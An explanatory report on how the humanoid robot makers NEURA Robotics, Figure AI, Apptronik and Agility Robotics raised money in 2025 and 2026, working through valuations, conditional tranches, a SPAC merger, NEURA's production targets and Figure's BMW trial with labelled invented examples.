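# How the humanoid robot makers NEURA, Figure, Apptronik and Agility raised their money in 2025 and 2026

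## Humanoid robots and how their makers are financed

A humanoid robot has arms and a roughly human build, usually with two legs, and is meant to work in places designed for people. Engineers have built such machines since the 1970s, mostly for research and display. More recently, companies have set out to sell them as labour, first in warehouses and factories and later in homes. This is expensive because a maker has to design the machine, train the software that controls it and equip a factory before customers pay much. Between September 2025 and November 2026, four makers raised or announced large sums for this purpose: the German company NEURA Robotics and the American companies Figure AI, Apptronik and Agility Robotics. In the table, a pre-money valuation is the agreed value of the company before the new investment, and a post-money valuation includes that investment.

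| Company | Date announced | Sum | Valuation | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEURA Robotics | 10 June 2026 | up to $1.4 billion | about $7 billion | Round announced; the sum is an upper limit |
| Figure AI | 16 September 2025 | more than $1 billion | $39 billion post-money | Commitments announced; press reports in October 2026 of talks on a further $1 billion |
| Apptronik | 11 February 2026 | $520 million | roughly $5.3 billion or more than $5.5 billion, depending on the report | Round closed |
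| Agility Robotics | 24 June 2026 | about $465 million | $2.5 billion pre-money | Merger closed on 4 November; shares on Nasdaq since 5 November |

By October 2026, Figure's round was a year old and Apptronik's was eight months old, while shareholders had not yet voted on Agility's deal. News summaries from that month put these deals side by side, which makes them look like one burst of investment.

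The valuations are less certain than the dates. Stanciuc (2026), in *NEURA Robotics raises up to $1.4B in record robotics round*, cites Bloomberg for NEURA's $7 billion valuation. Bloomberg's *Humanoid Firm Apptronik Triples Valuation to Over $5.5 Billion* (2026) gives the higher figure for Apptronik, and Dallas Innovates' *AT&T Ventures Among New Backers as Humanoid Robotics Startup Apptronik Nears $1B* gives the lower one. Figure announced its $39 billion valuation itself, and Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026), an early-December profile of the company's founder, still gives that as the latest valuation.

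### The human shape

Most factory robots are arms bolted to the floor. They repeat a programmed path quickly and with great force, and they usually stand behind a fence because they would hit anyone who stepped into that path. Many warehouses also use wheeled robots, which carry shelves or carts across a flat floor but generally cannot pick anything up. This leaves some work that people still do by hand, such as lifting a plastic tote off a cart and setting it on a conveyor. Agility sells its two-legged robot, Digit, to do this work. Rojas (2026), in *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker*, reports that Amazon began testing Digit in 2023 by having it move empty totes.

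The main argument for the human shape is that the workplace can stay as it is. Aisles, shelves, stairs, door handles and hand tools are sized for human bodies, and a machine with a similar reach and width can in principle use all of them. Rebuilding the site around conveyors and fixed arms may well be cheaper per item once it runs, but the owner pays for it in advance and is then stuck with the layout. Another argument is that if one design can do many jobs, its maker can produce it in large numbers and spread the cost of development, whereas much factory automation is designed for a single site. The farm-machinery company AGCO, for example, plans to try Digit in 2027 at a plant in Kansas, where the same robots would sort and stack parts and put totes into storage.

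The first difficulty is balance, because a two-legged robot has to work its motors constantly to stay upright. Factory machines usually respond to a safety problem by cutting the power, but a humanoid without power falls over. Agility's coming model, Digit 5, is nearly six feet tall and can carry 50 pounds by the company's account, so a fall is itself a hazard. This may be why the fences have not disappeared. Rojas describes Digit as a robot that needs no safety cage, but an Agility spokesperson told GeekWire that the company's next generation "will be the first cooperatively safe humanoid", meaning one fit to share a space with people. That seems to imply that the present model does not qualify.

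More joints also make a robot more expensive and more likely to break down. A common industrial arm has six powered joints, and a humanoid with working hands has several times as many, each with its own motor, gearing and sensors. As an invented example, suppose that each joint has a 1% chance of failing in a given month, that failures are independent, and that one failure stops the robot. A six-joint arm then has a 0.99⁶, or about 94%, chance of running all month without a failure, and a humanoid with 30 joints has a 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, chance. To match the arm, the humanoid's joints would have to fail about one-fifth as often.

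The argument from existing workplaces also supports arms and a human reach more strongly than it supports legs. Warehouse floors are flat, and a humanlike torso on a wheeled base could do much of the same work without losing its balance when the power goes off. Legs are worth having where there are stairs, kerbs or clutter, or where space is tight, since a wheeled base has to be wide or heavy to keep the robot from tipping over while it lifts something high. Their value therefore depends on how common such places are among paying customers. Rojas lists the durability and cost of humanoids in warehouse work among the open questions.

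### How the robots learn

A programmer can give a fenced arm its path in coordinates because the part always arrives at the same spot. A humanoid has to handle a tote that may be slightly out of place, so its makers train neural networks instead. One source of training data is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely, often with a headset and hand controllers, while a computer records the camera images and the movements at each moment. Engineers then adjust the network until, given the images, it produces movements close to the operator's. This data is good, but each hour of it takes a person at least an hour to produce. The other main source is simulation, in which thousands of virtual copies of the robot run at once in a physics program and a training algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, such as staying upright while walking forward. Engineers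 randomly vary the friction, weights and delays between runs so that the network does not depend on details that the program models incorrectly. Simulation works well for walking and balance but is harder to use for handling objects, because contact between fingers and soft or slippery things is difficult to model.

The network that brings this together is often a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction ("put the box on the shelf") and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start from a model already trained on images and text from the internet, so it has some grasp of what a box and a shelf are, and then train it further on recorded robot movements. A faster controller typically turns the model's output into motor commands and keeps the robot upright. Developers hope that a robot with such a model will handle objects and instructions that were not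 in its training data, but how far this holds outside demonstrations is disputed. This method is also one reason the companies need so much capital. Figure (2025) announced that it would spend part of its new money on Nvidia processors for training and simulation and on collecting video of people working in complex settings. NEURA Robotics is building what it calls Gyms, large training sites that combine simulation with sensor data from real robots.

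### How a funding round sets a price

NEURA, Figure and Apptronik raised their money in venture rounds. In a venture round a private company creates new shares and sells them to a group of investors at an agreed price. Two formulas cover the basic arithmetic:

post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new money

new investors' share = new money ÷ post-money valuation

Suppose an invented company has 90 million shares. The founders and the investors agree that it is worth $900 million before the round, or $10 a share. The investors pay $100 million for 10 million new shares. The company now has 100 million shares and a post-money valuation of $1 billion, and the investors own 10% of it. If the $900 million had been the post-money valuation, the same $100 million would have bought 11.1%.

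Careful reporters make clear whether a valuation includes the new investment, but newspapers do not always do so. Mascarenhas and Drew reported in *Skild AI Round Gets Pricier as Robot Fever Rises* that the robot-software company Skild AI was close to raising $500 million at $4.2 billion, "not including the investment", which is a pre-money valuation. The post-money valuation would be $4.7 billion and the investors' share about 10.6%. Bloomberg's *AI Robotics Lab in Talks to Nab $1 Billion* (2026) gave a post-money valuation for another software company, Physical Intelligence, of more than $11 billion "including dollars raised".

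Figure's investors put in about $1 billion at a post-money valuation of $39 billion, so they bought about 2.6% of the company. Apptronik's investors bought between 9% and 10% under either reported valuation, if both are post-money. For NEURA, the full $1.4 billion would buy 20% if the $7 billion valuation is post-money and about 17% if it is pre-money. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) states that Agility's $2.5 billion valuation is pre-money, so it is not directly comparable with Figure's $39 billion. Adding the new money gives Agility a post-money valuation of roughly $3 billion, ignoring the complications of a stock market listing.

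The buyers of less than 3% of Figure therefore set the price for the rest. Every such valuation is the price of the newest share multiplied by the total number of shares. Suppose that a year later another investor pays the invented company $20 million for one million new shares, at $20 each. There are now 101 million shares, and the post-money valuation is $2.02 billion. The $20 million payment has raised the company's stated value by more than $1 billion, although nobody has offered to buy the other shares at that price.

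The number still has some meaning, because the investors risked their own money, usually after looking at the company's books. But the most enthusiastic buyers set the price, and people who think a private company is overpriced have little way to bet against it. Venture investors also commonly get shares with extra rights, such as the right to take their money back first if the company is sold. If the invented company were sold for only $100 million and the first-round investors' claim ranked first, they might get all of their $100 million back, and the founders would get nothing. The investors' shares are therefore worth more than the founders', and pricing them all alike overstates the company's total value. Figure also has few sales to check the price against. Ma, Mascarenhas and Pau listed it among humanoid startups that had raised capital "despite little to no revenue".

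The distinction between pre-money and post-money also affects how Figure's later talks should be read. IT之家's *黄仁勋焦虑AI需求降温，曝英伟达拟再投10亿美元加码人形机器人企业Figure* (2026), relaying The Information, reports that Nvidia had discussed investing another $1 billion in Figure, and that Figure was seeking money at about $38 billion pre-money, the same valuation as a year earlier. The pre-money figures do match, since the 2025 round's $39 billion post-money valuation less the $1 billion raised is $38 billion. Existing shareholders, however, should compare the old post-money valuation with the new pre-money one, because both cover the shares that existed after the 2025 round (if Figure has issued none since). The price per share would then have fallen by about 2.6%, which is effectively no change given how rounded the figures are, but certainly not a rise.

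### Announced, committed and received

A funding sum in a headline may be money that a company hopes to raise, money that investors have promised, or money it has already received. Investors often pay in tranches, which are instalments due at a later date or only when the company meets a condition. For example, a hypothetical round of "up to $100 million" might consist of $40 million at signing, $30 million when a factory opens and $30 million when the factory has made its thousandth robot. Until the factory opens, the company has received only $40 million. NEURA Robotics used the words "up to" for its $1.4 billion, so that sum is a maximum.

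Figure instead announced more than $1 billion in "committed capital". A commitment is a promise to pay, so it is unclear from this wording how much Figure had received by September 2025. The amount was also less than Figure had sought. Reuters' *Robotics startup Figure AI in talks for new funding* had earlier relayed a Bloomberg report that the company was in talks to raise $1.5 billion at a valuation of $39.5 billion. If that valuation was post-money, the pre-money valuation was $38 billion then too, and only the amount of new money shrank. Apptronik (2026), by contrast, announced that it had closed its round, which is when investors normally sign the final contracts and pay.

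The amounts in Agility's deal are public because companies that list on the stock market must disclose them. Agility merged with a SPAC, a listed company with no business of its own that raises cash in order to merge with a private one. In June 2026, the deal was expected to provide roughly $620 million, including about $420 million in cash that the SPAC already held in trust (Turoczy, 2026, *Agility SPAC merger approved, with Nasdaq trading expected November 5, 2026*). But SPAC shareholders may take their cash back, and holders of about 61.5% of the shares with that right did so, leaving some $164 million in the trust. Selected investors had committed a further $201 million in a private share sale, and Agility had already received $100 million from a separate sale of equity after the June announcement. The total was $465 million before transaction fees, a quarter less than expected in June.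 Without the additional $100 million, it would have been $365 million, or 59% of the June figure.

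## NEURA Robotics: up to $1.4 billion for a German maker

NEURA Robotics, based in Metzingen near Stuttgart, announced its Series C (usually a company's third main venture round) on 10 June 2026. Tether, which issues the most widely used stablecoin, a digital token designed to stay worth one dollar, led the round. Qualcomm, Nvidia, Amazon, Bosch and Schaeffler also invested, and most of them are NEURA's business partners. The other investors NEURA named were the European Investment Bank (the European Union's lending arm), the semiconductor fund imec.xpand, and the investment firms Lingotto Horizon and InterAlpen Partners.

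### From Han's Robot Germany to NEURA

David Reger founded the company in 2019, after starting and running automation businesses in Switzerland. It was then called Han's Robot Germany GmbH, sharing a name with Han's Robot, a maker of robot arms in Shenzhen. According to its first annual accounts, Neura Robotics' *Jahresabschluss zum Geschäftsjahr vom 28.01.2019 bis zum 31.12.2019* (2021), it had an average of 12 employees and lost €1.46 million in 2019. Nearly all of its debt was €2.52 million owed to its shareholders, so the owners were funding the start with loans. The accounts do not name them. In February 2024, *Neura Robotics GmbH*, Digital Manufacturing Magazin's page of articles on the company, carried a headline about a robot maker moving production from China to Germany. The old name and this move suggest that NEURA started out close to the Chinese company, but they do not show how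 much of its present technology comes from there.

NEURA's earlier rounds were much smaller. The encyclopedia article *Neura Robotics* records $55 million in July 2023, and another €15 million came from the United States that October. Wiley Industry News' *Neura Robotics receives million-euro investment* (2025) reported that Lingotto led a €120 million Series B in January 2025, with BlueCrest Capital Management and the Volvo Cars Tech Fund among the investors. The upper limit of the Series C is about eleven times the Series B. NEURA had a little over 300 employees around the time of the Series B, and by February 2026 it reported more than 1,200. Some of them probably came with ek robotics, a maker of driverless transport vehicles that NEURA bought in October 2025.

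The humanoid, 4NE1 (pronounced "for anyone"), is the newest of more than half a dozen robots that NEURA sells, according to SiliconANGLE's *Neura Robotics to raise up to $1.4B from Nvidia-backed consortium* (2026). The older products are mostly arms. Cyber Valley, a German research network that NEURA joined, describes MAiRA as an arm that detects nearby people without touching them, and LARA as a lighter arm. NEURA also makes service robots and mobile robots that carry goods. When NEURA gives a figure for "robots" or "orders", much of it may therefore refer to arms and vehicles.

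### What "up to" covers

The full $1.4 billion depends on NEURA reaching certain performance milestones, a person familiar with the deal told CNBC, according to NDTV. The German news agency dpa reported that NEURA had not disclosed how much each investor was contributing or how much had already been paid (Die Zeit, *Deutsche Robotikfirma sammelt Milliardensumme ein*, 2026). The milestones are not public either. They could be robots delivered, revenue, or something easier to reach, such as opening a factory, and the value of the funding promise depends heavily on which they are.

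The conditions also affect the valuation of about $7 billion. If this figure is post-money and includes the whole $1.4 billion, the pre-money valuation is $5.6 billion. If the investors had paid, for example, half at signing, NEURA would then have been worth $6.3 billion on the agreed terms, and the investors would have owned 11% of it instead of 20%. The remaining $700 million of the headline valuation would be money that NEURA would receive only if it met the conditions.

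Reports of NEURA's valuation varied widely before June. In November 2025 sources told the *Financial Times* that a round of about €1 billion would value the company at €8 billion to €10 billion. By March 2026 Bloomberg's sources put the valuation at €4 billion, or about $4.8 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Humanoid robot maker Neura Robotics reportedly raising $1.2B in funding* (2026). Even if that was a pre-money figure, adding the full $1.4 billion gives only $6.2 billion, less than the $7 billion reported in June. Either the valuation rose during the spring or one of the press figures is wrong. A rise is plausible, since NDTV cites data from the research firm Dealroom showing that robotics companies had already raised $55.8 billion in 2026, almost double the amount for the previous year.

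It is also unclear when the round was finished. Van der Hoeven's *NEURA Robotics' reported €1 billion round stimulates Europe's humanoid robot ambitions* notes that the data service MarketScreener listed a round of this kind as completed on 5 March 2026, led by Tether, Amazon and Prime Capital. The accounting firm KPMG listed $1.8 billion for NEURA in the same quarter, and nobody has publicly explained the difference. No report confirms that the €1 billion reported in March was the money already paid and the rest was the part with conditions. Databases often mark a round as complete once the parties have signed, regardless of when the money is paid.

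The European Investment Bank lists €40 million for NEURA, signed on 21 January 2026, in *TECHEU VD* (2026), its public record of the project. "VD" stands for venture debt, a loan to a young company that ordinary banks would usually consider too risky. The bank also mentions a fixed rate and a long repayment period, which fit a loan rather than an ordinary purchase of shares. The deal may still include a claim on shares. Noerr (2026), the law firm that advised the bank, states that it regularly works on the bank's venture loans and that these typically come with warrants or similar extras. A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. In an invented example, a lender with a warrant for 10,000 shares at $10 each would gain $400,000 on top of its interest if the shares rose to $50. Whether NEURA's loan includes a warrant is not public.

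At about $48 million, the loan is 3.4% of the $1.4 billion, if the bank is contributing nothing else. It is still large for the European Investment Bank, which reported putting €1.0 billion of venture debt into 37 companies in 2024, or about €27 million each (European Investment Bank, 2025). The bank argued that its loan would signal quality to other investors, and it signed while they were reportedly still negotiating.

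NEURA called the round the largest ever for a "full-stack" robotics company, presumably meaning one that develops both the machines and their software. NEURA's announced maximum is larger than the commitments of more than $1 billion that Figure had announced, but NEURA would have to receive more than 71% of that maximum to pass $1 billion. The claim also depends on the definition of "full-stack". Waymo, the driverless-car company, has raised larger rounds, but NEURA can exclude it because it fits its technology to cars that other firms build. Tether (2026) more cautiously called the deal "one of the largest private investment rounds in humanoid robotics". *Robotics Company Sets New German VC Financing Record* (2026), from the German government's trade agency, Germany Trade & Invest, called it the largest financing round ever in Germany, whereas dpa called it one of the largest.

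### Why a stablecoin company led the round

Part of the explanation is that Tether has profits and excess reserves to invest in other industries. It also wants NEURA to use two of its products. The first is a kit for building digital wallets into the robots. The wallets are "self-custodial", meaning that whoever holds the cryptographic keys controls the money, and no bank or exchange keeps it for them. Tether expects robots to receive small payments for finished tasks and to pay other machines, within limits that people set in advance. The second product, QVAC, runs AI models on the robot itself instead of in a data centre.

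QVAC meets a real need. A robot that is about to drop something cannot wait for an answer over the network, and manufacturers do not want their machines to stop when the connection fails. NEURA could also meet this need with other software.

The wallets are harder to justify. A factory that owns its robots does not pay them, and one that rents them can pay the supplier by monthly invoice. Payments between machines might be useful where robots with different owners trade very small services, for example when a delivery robot pays a building's lift for each ride. Even then, the owners could keep a running total and settle it monthly through ordinary accounts. Tether's argument therefore depends on such trades becoming so frequent, between parties who know each other so little, that ordinary billing is too slow or expensive. If that does not happen, Tether still owns shares in a robot maker.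 It hired Porsche Consulting to examine NEURA's business and operations and Deloitte to examine its finances and taxes, so it had more information than the public does.

### The gyms and the Neuraverse

When Amazon (2026) and NEURA announced a cooperation in April, they pointed out that robots have a fraction of the trillions of data points that language models learn from on the internet. NEURA plans to produce the missing training data in its gyms and distribute the results through a platform called the Neuraverse.

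The process starts in a gym, where robots practise tasks with real objects and record their sensor data. Engineers then use the recordings to train a model. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Neura Robotics in Metzingen* reported in July 2026 that NEURA was planning a new gym in Aachen. NEURA's own model, Neuron AI, introduced in October (NEURA Robotics, 2026), is a "perception-language-action" model. It adds touch, sound, the state of the robot's own body, and memory to the vision-language-action approach. Touch is a sensible addition because a hand that closes around an object usually hides it from the camera, so the robot has to feel whether the object is slipping.

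The Neuraverse is NEURA's platform for sharing skills that robots have learned. If a robot in a gym learns to place boxes on a shelf, for example, NEURA can offer that skill on the platform. A customer's robot can then load it and perhaps practise a little on the customer's own shelves. While it works, the robot sends back data, including data on its failures. Engineers use this data to retrain the model, and every robot that uses the skill gets the improved version. Customers can also develop their own applications and sell them to others on the platform, according to the European Investment Bank. NEURA wants to let other manufacturers train their robots there too, according to eWeek's *Germany's Neura Robotics Hits $7B Valuation, Plans to Build 6,000 Humanoid Robots*.

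This approach is attractive because the data grows with the number of robots. One person controlling a robot remotely produces at most eight hours of recordings in a working day. A thousand robots working 16 hours a day would produce 16,000 hours, at little extra cost. But a robot that packs the same box all day mostly records the same movement, so the useful part of those 16,000 hours may be small.

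Sharing skills between different robots is also difficult. A model trained on an arm with a two-fingered gripper learns commands for that arm's joints, which don't work on a humanoid with five-fingered hands. Engineers can instead train a model to plan the path of the hand and have each robot calculate its own joint movements, but the grip still differs. Customers may also object. A car maker could be reluctant to send recordings from its production line to a platform that also improves its competitors' robots, and rival robot makers would have to depend on NEURA.

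NEURA already sells arms with sensors, which gives it one advantage over a company that makes only humanoids. Reger told The Robot Report after the Series B that these arms were in the field and already streaming the right data for building AI models. Data from arms should help with grasping and assembly, though not with walking. The main test of this advantage is how many hours of practice a robot saves by loading a skill learned by a different kind of robot, and neither NEURA nor Tether gave that number when they announced the round.

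### Orders and sales

In January 2025 Reger said that NEURA had secured €1 billion in customer orders, as Robotics 24/7's *10 humanoid robot companies preparing for commercial deployment* reported. Asked in Börsen-Zeitung's *Interview with David Reger, Neura Robotics* how such a young company had so many orders, he pointed to its sales model. More than ten partners build NEURA's technology into their own products and sell them through their existing networks. This makes a large order book more believable, since an established robot company can place a bigger order than a single factory. But it also makes the total harder to interpret, because a partner may have promised to buy a fixed number of robots or may have agreed only on prices and a rough quantity, with orders to follow when its own customers buy. NEURA has not published the contracts, so it is unknown how much of the €1 billion is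 firm.

By June 2026, NEURA had changed its wording, stating that its "existing orderbook and strategic deployment pipeline exceed $1 billion". This is a weaker claim than €1 billion in orders, because a pipeline normally includes deals that a company hopes to sign, and $1 billion was worth less than €1 billion at the 2026 exchange rate. Both statements can be true, since "exceed" sets no upper limit, but after 17 months of rapid growth one would expect firm orders alone to have passed the old figure. In the same announcement, Stephen George of InterAlpen Partners, a NEURA investor, refers to a "multi-billion Euro order book", but the company's own lower figure is safer to use.

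Sales are far below either number. In an older factsheet, NEURA Robotics put "business growth", presumably meaning revenue, at a mid double-digit million euro amount for 2024, with a triple-digit million target for 2025. If the 2024 figure was around €50 million, an order book of €1 billion equals 20 years of sales at that rate, or ten years at €100 million. That could make sense for a company that expects to grow several times over, but customers would receive most of the robots years after ordering them and might change their minds. The filed accounts for 2019 contain only a short balance sheet and notes, without a revenue figure, and the reports on the Series C include no audited figure for a later year.

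*The list of investors sends a signal*, published by the Hannover Messe industrial fair, was also cautious. It treated the order book and the production target as the company's aspirations, which still had to be tested in industry. The hurdles it listed were the cost of each use, reliability, safety, maintenance and connection to existing factory systems.

### Millions of robots by 2030

NEURA wants to use the new money to expand series production "to multi-million robots by 2030". Its last known capacity was 6,000 humanoids a year, which Reger wanted to raise to tens of thousands in 2027, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by NDTV. eWeek's headline presented the 6,000 as the number of robots NEURA planned to build in 2026, but a factory can produce less than its capacity. NEURA has not disclosed how many humanoids it has delivered.

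The growth that the target requires is simple to work out. Between 2026 and 2030 there are four yearly steps, so:

yearly growth factor = (output in 2030 ÷ output in 2026)^(1/4)

Actual output in 2026 may be well below 6,000 if the factory runs below capacity, or above 6,000 if one counts robot arms, which the 2030 target includes. The table therefore also shows two invented starting points, one lower and one higher. Because "multi-million" is inexact, the columns show two million, the lowest whole number of millions that fits the phrase, and five million as an example of a higher reading.

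| Robots made in 2026 | Yearly growth factor for 2 million in 2030 | Yearly growth factor for 5 million in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (invented) | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| 6,000 (humanoid capacity) | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| 20,000 (invented) | 3.2 | 4.0 |

To get from 6,000 robots a year to even two million in 2030, NEURA would have to multiply its annual output by about 4.3 four years in a row. The target could also mean the total built by the end of 2030, but that would lower the factor only to about 4.0, because with such fast growth most of the total comes from the last year.

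Demand would have to grow as quickly. The consultancy McKinsey estimates that the world market for humanoids could reach $28 billion by 2030, according to NDTV. If NEURA captured that entire market by selling two million humanoids that year, it would receive $14,000 for each. Some of the two million would be arms, so NEURA would need to sell fewer humanoids, but it would also have competitors. The financing is also small relative to the target. It comes to $700 per robot if $1.4 billion is spread over two million, so customers or lenders would have to pay for nearly all of the parts and much of the factory space. The €459 million project that the European Investment Bank is helping to finance is for research, development and sales teams.

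NEURA's partners are the best argument in its favour. They already have sales networks, and Bosch and Schaeffler know how to make parts by the million. Arms are also much easier to build than humanoids. NEURA could therefore grow fast, perhaps doubling its output every year for some time, but doubling from 6,000 gives only 96,000 robots in 2030. Reger told The Robot Report that "scaling hardware is actually hard". His target for 2027 will be an earlier test, since even 30,000 humanoids would be five times the capacity he gave in June 2026.

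## Figure AI: $1 billion at a $39 billion valuation

Figure AI, based in San Jose, California, makes only humanoids, so its production numbers, unlike NEURA's, do not include robot arms and vehicles. Brett Adcock founded the company in 2022 and runs it. On 16 September 2025, Figure announced its Series C, with more than $1 billion in commitments at a post-money valuation of $39 billion. Parkway Venture Capital led the round. Figure named ten other investors: Nvidia, Salesforce, the venture arms of Intel, Qualcomm, LG and T-Mobile, and the financial firms Brookfield, Macquarie Capital, Tamarack Global and Align Ventures.

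SiliconANGLE's *Humanoid robot startup Figure raises $1B+ at $39B valuation* (2025) noted that the valuation was 15 times that of the previous round. The Robot Report reported that Figure had raised $675 million at a $2.6 billion valuation in early 2024, from investors including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI's startup fund and Jeff Bezos. If that was a post-money valuation, the 2024 investors got 26% of the company. The 2025 investors paid about half as much again for about 2.6%. The share price rose slightly less than the valuation, to about 14.6 times its 2024 level ($38 billion ÷ $2.6 billion), because the $39 billion includes the new money. Any shares Figure issued to staff between the rounds would lower that multiple further.

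### Parkway, Align and the single-company funds

Figure had set aside most of the round for two little-known venture firms, Parkway and Align. *Forbes* reported this in October 2026 in a profile called *Figure's Brett Adcock Sold Investors A Humanoid Future. Now He Has To Build It*, and 周 (2026), in *390亿美元，全球具身智能顶流Figure的三重泡沫*, relays the details in Chinese. The term sheet, a short document that fixes the main conditions of a round before lawyers write the contracts, reserved $1.2 billion for the two firms. Neither had enough assets to pay that much. Figure was seeking $1.5 billion at the time, according to the Bloomberg report that OODA Loop cites, so Parkway and Align were to provide 80% of it. (周 gives the target as $15 billion, which looks like a misplaced decimal point.)

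Parkway and Align had both already invested in Figure in 2024. New York-based Parkway has made a "series of investments" in the company, according to its lawyers at DLA Piper (2025). In *Align Ventures Invests in Figure’s $1 Billion+ Series C Financing* (2025), Align's lawyers at Cooley describe Align as a fund for consumer brands and technologies.

Parkway and Align filled their parts of the round through single-company funds. The manager of such a fund sets up a legal entity, collects money from several investors and buys shares in one company in the entity's name. Figure then deals with one shareholder instead of perhaps hundreds, and the fund's investors usually have no vote and see little of Figure's accounts. Align accepted as little as $100,000 from an investor.

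This makes the price weaker evidence of Figure's value, because of how the managers of these funds earn their money. Suppose a manager collects $100 million for shares in one company, charges a 5% fee on top and keeps 20% of any profit on the shares. If the shares double, the manager earns $25 million. If they become worthless, the manager still has the $5 million fee and the investors bear the whole loss. An ordinary venture fund charges similar fees, but it may hold 30 companies, and its manager's 20% usually applies to their combined profit, so overpaying for one company reduces what the manager earns on the others. A single-company fund has no other profits to reduce, so its manager has a strong reason to complete the deal and a weaker one to argue about the price. Parkway and Align may have set different terms, but they also had the value of their older shares to consider. The new round's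 price turned $10 million invested in 2024 into up to $146 million on paper.

That does not make the price fictitious. Figure can spend money from a single-company fund like any other money, and small venture firms often set one up when a company they have already invested in needs more than their main fund can supply. Nvidia, Brookfield, Macquarie and Intel's venture arm also bought in, and investors in the same round normally pay the same price per share. These large organisations can examine a company for themselves, although some also had business reasons to invest.

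Bloomberg reported the funding talks in February 2025, and seven months later Figure announced the round at about the same valuation but with less money. Fortune (2025) put Figure's total funding at more than $700 million in April 2025, before the Series C, and *Figure Commits $3.5 Billion To Nvidia-Backed Nscale* (Koetsier, 2026) put it at $1.9 billion in September 2026, so the round raised about $1.2 billion at most. Figure therefore sold between a fifth and a third less than it wanted. Parkway and Align probably took less than the $1.2 billion reserved for them, since nine other named firms also invested. The price was probably close to the most that buyers would pay, because Figure kept it about the same for seven months and still had not sold the whole amount.

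### The forecast behind the price

Adcock has said publicly that Figure could place 100,000 robots over four years with BMW and a second customer he did not name. According to 周, investors in a single-company fund received a memo that forecast $9 billion of annual recurring revenue from those robots. That is $90,000 per robot per year, or $7,500 a month. Adcock has talked of renting out home robots for $500 or $600 a month, so the forecast only makes sense for robots in factories and warehouses.

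A rough calculation gives an idea of how much confidence in this forecast the valuation required. Suppose an investor thinks that a company with $9 billion in recurring revenue would be worth ten times as much, or $90 billion, and wants a return of 20% for each of the four years of waiting:

value today = $90 billion ÷ 1.2⁴ ≈ $43 billion

Paying $39 billion is then reasonable only if the investor is about 90% sure that the forecast will come true. This assumes that failure would leave the company worth nothing, and it ignores the new shares Figure will have to sell. An investor who expects the company to be worth 20 times its revenue needs to be only about 45% sure. These multiples are hypothetical, and an investor who believes in household robots would also count a much larger market. But by October 2026, one year into the four-year period, Figure had built about 1,000 of its current robots,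 or 1% of the 100,000.

Adcock had also raised money early at Archer Aviation, an air-taxi company he co-founded. It raised $858 million through a SPAC merger in 2021, before it had made a commercial flight.

### The $1 billion reported in October 2026

The $1 billion reported in October 2026 was a possible new investment by Nvidia, separate from the money Figure had announced a year earlier. According to IT之家, The Information based its report on a single unnamed person. Other outlets used firmer wording as they picked up the story. The News International writes that Nvidia "has been in talks" in *Nvidia eyes major investment in Figure AI robotics* (2026), and Blake (2026), in *Figure AI Investment from Nvidia Values Firm at $38B*, reports talks under a heading that describes Nvidia as planning the investment.

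The most likely explanation for the familiar price is that Figure was extending its Series C, which means selling more shares on the terms of the round it had already announced. A Figure director told *Forbes* that the company was completing an extension worth "billions" of dollars, according to 周, but the company declined to confirm that it was raising money. A new round at $38 billion pre-money would imply a small fall in the share price. In an extension, the $38 billion could instead be the value before any Series C money came in, so the shares would cost the same as in 2025, and another $1 billion would take the post-money valuation to $40 billion.

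Neither Figure nor Nvidia had announced a closing by early December 2026, but some new money has probably arrived. *Figure CEO Brett Adcock* (Koetsier, 2026) reports from a staff meeting that the company had over $2 billion in cash. Figure published a video of the meeting on 22 October. The company had raised only $1.9 billion in total up to September, and it had been paying engineers and building robots throughout. Part of the extension may have come in, perhaps from Nvidia. The cloud company Nscale also contributed, taking a stake of undisclosed size in September, according to The Next Web's *Nscale is selling Figure $3.5bn of compute* (2026). Alternatively, "cash" may have been used loosely to include promised money.

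The same director said that Figure's next full round, the Series D, would be at a much higher valuation. If so, an extension is an expensive way to raise money. For example, a hypothetical $3 billion investment would buy 7.1% of Figure in the extension, at a post-money valuation of $42 billion, but only 3.7% at double the 2025 valuation. A company that expects the higher price soon would normally wait, unless it needs the money now or cannot yet get that price.

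Figure faces large bills, including at least $3.5 billion for computing from Nscale. Its data collection alone costs $8.1 million a week, or about $420 million a year, according to 东方财富网's *Figure大会透露未来路线* (2026). But investors were generally willing to fund humanoid startups, which by The Next Web's count had raised $8.6 billion in 2026 by early September, about 1.8 times the total for all of 2025. Figure's unchanged valuation in such a year suggests that its 2025 valuation already included much of the progress it made afterwards.

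### One robot in the body shop

More is known about Figure's work for BMW than about its work for any other customer. BMW first tried the previous model, Figure 02, in 2024 at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. BMW Group reported afterwards that the robot could place complex parts with millimetre accuracy. It also said that there were no Figure robots at the plant and no definite timetable for bringing any there.

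A longer trial followed in 2025. On social media, Adcock described a fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations for BMW. BMW said one robot was working and a second was on site so the two could take turns charging. Fortune asked BMW about the difference between its description and what Adcock had publicised that February. BMW referred the questions to Adcock, and neither he nor his company responded.

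The numbers in Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* fit BMW's version. The robot picked up sheet-metal parts and placed three at a time on a fixture, where ordinary robot arms welded them. It worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts. With one robot working at a time, 1,250 hours would take 125 shifts, or 25 weeks, which is close to the "six months of daily runtime" that Figure reports. Five robots working side by side would have accumulated about 6,000 hours in that time.

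The same numbers give a rough idea of the robot's speed. At three parts a load, 90,000 parts is 30,000 loads, which matches the 30,000 cars that Figure and BMW both mention. Dividing the running time by the loads gives:

1,250 hours × 3,600 seconds ÷ 30,000 loads = 150 seconds per load

The job required an 84-second cycle, including 37 seconds for loading. The robot therefore completed a little over half as many loads as that pace would allow. It may have waited for a slower line, worked slowly itself, or needed resetting.

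Figure published its reliability targets but not the results. The robot was meant to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles per shift, without anyone having to pause or reset it. At the average of 240 loads a shift, the first target still allows two failed loads, which the robot would have had to correct itself to meet the second. Figure reports that the forearm failed more often than any other component of the robot. It had to fit motors, electronics and moving cables into a tight space that was hard to cool. For the next model, Figure removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the forearm.

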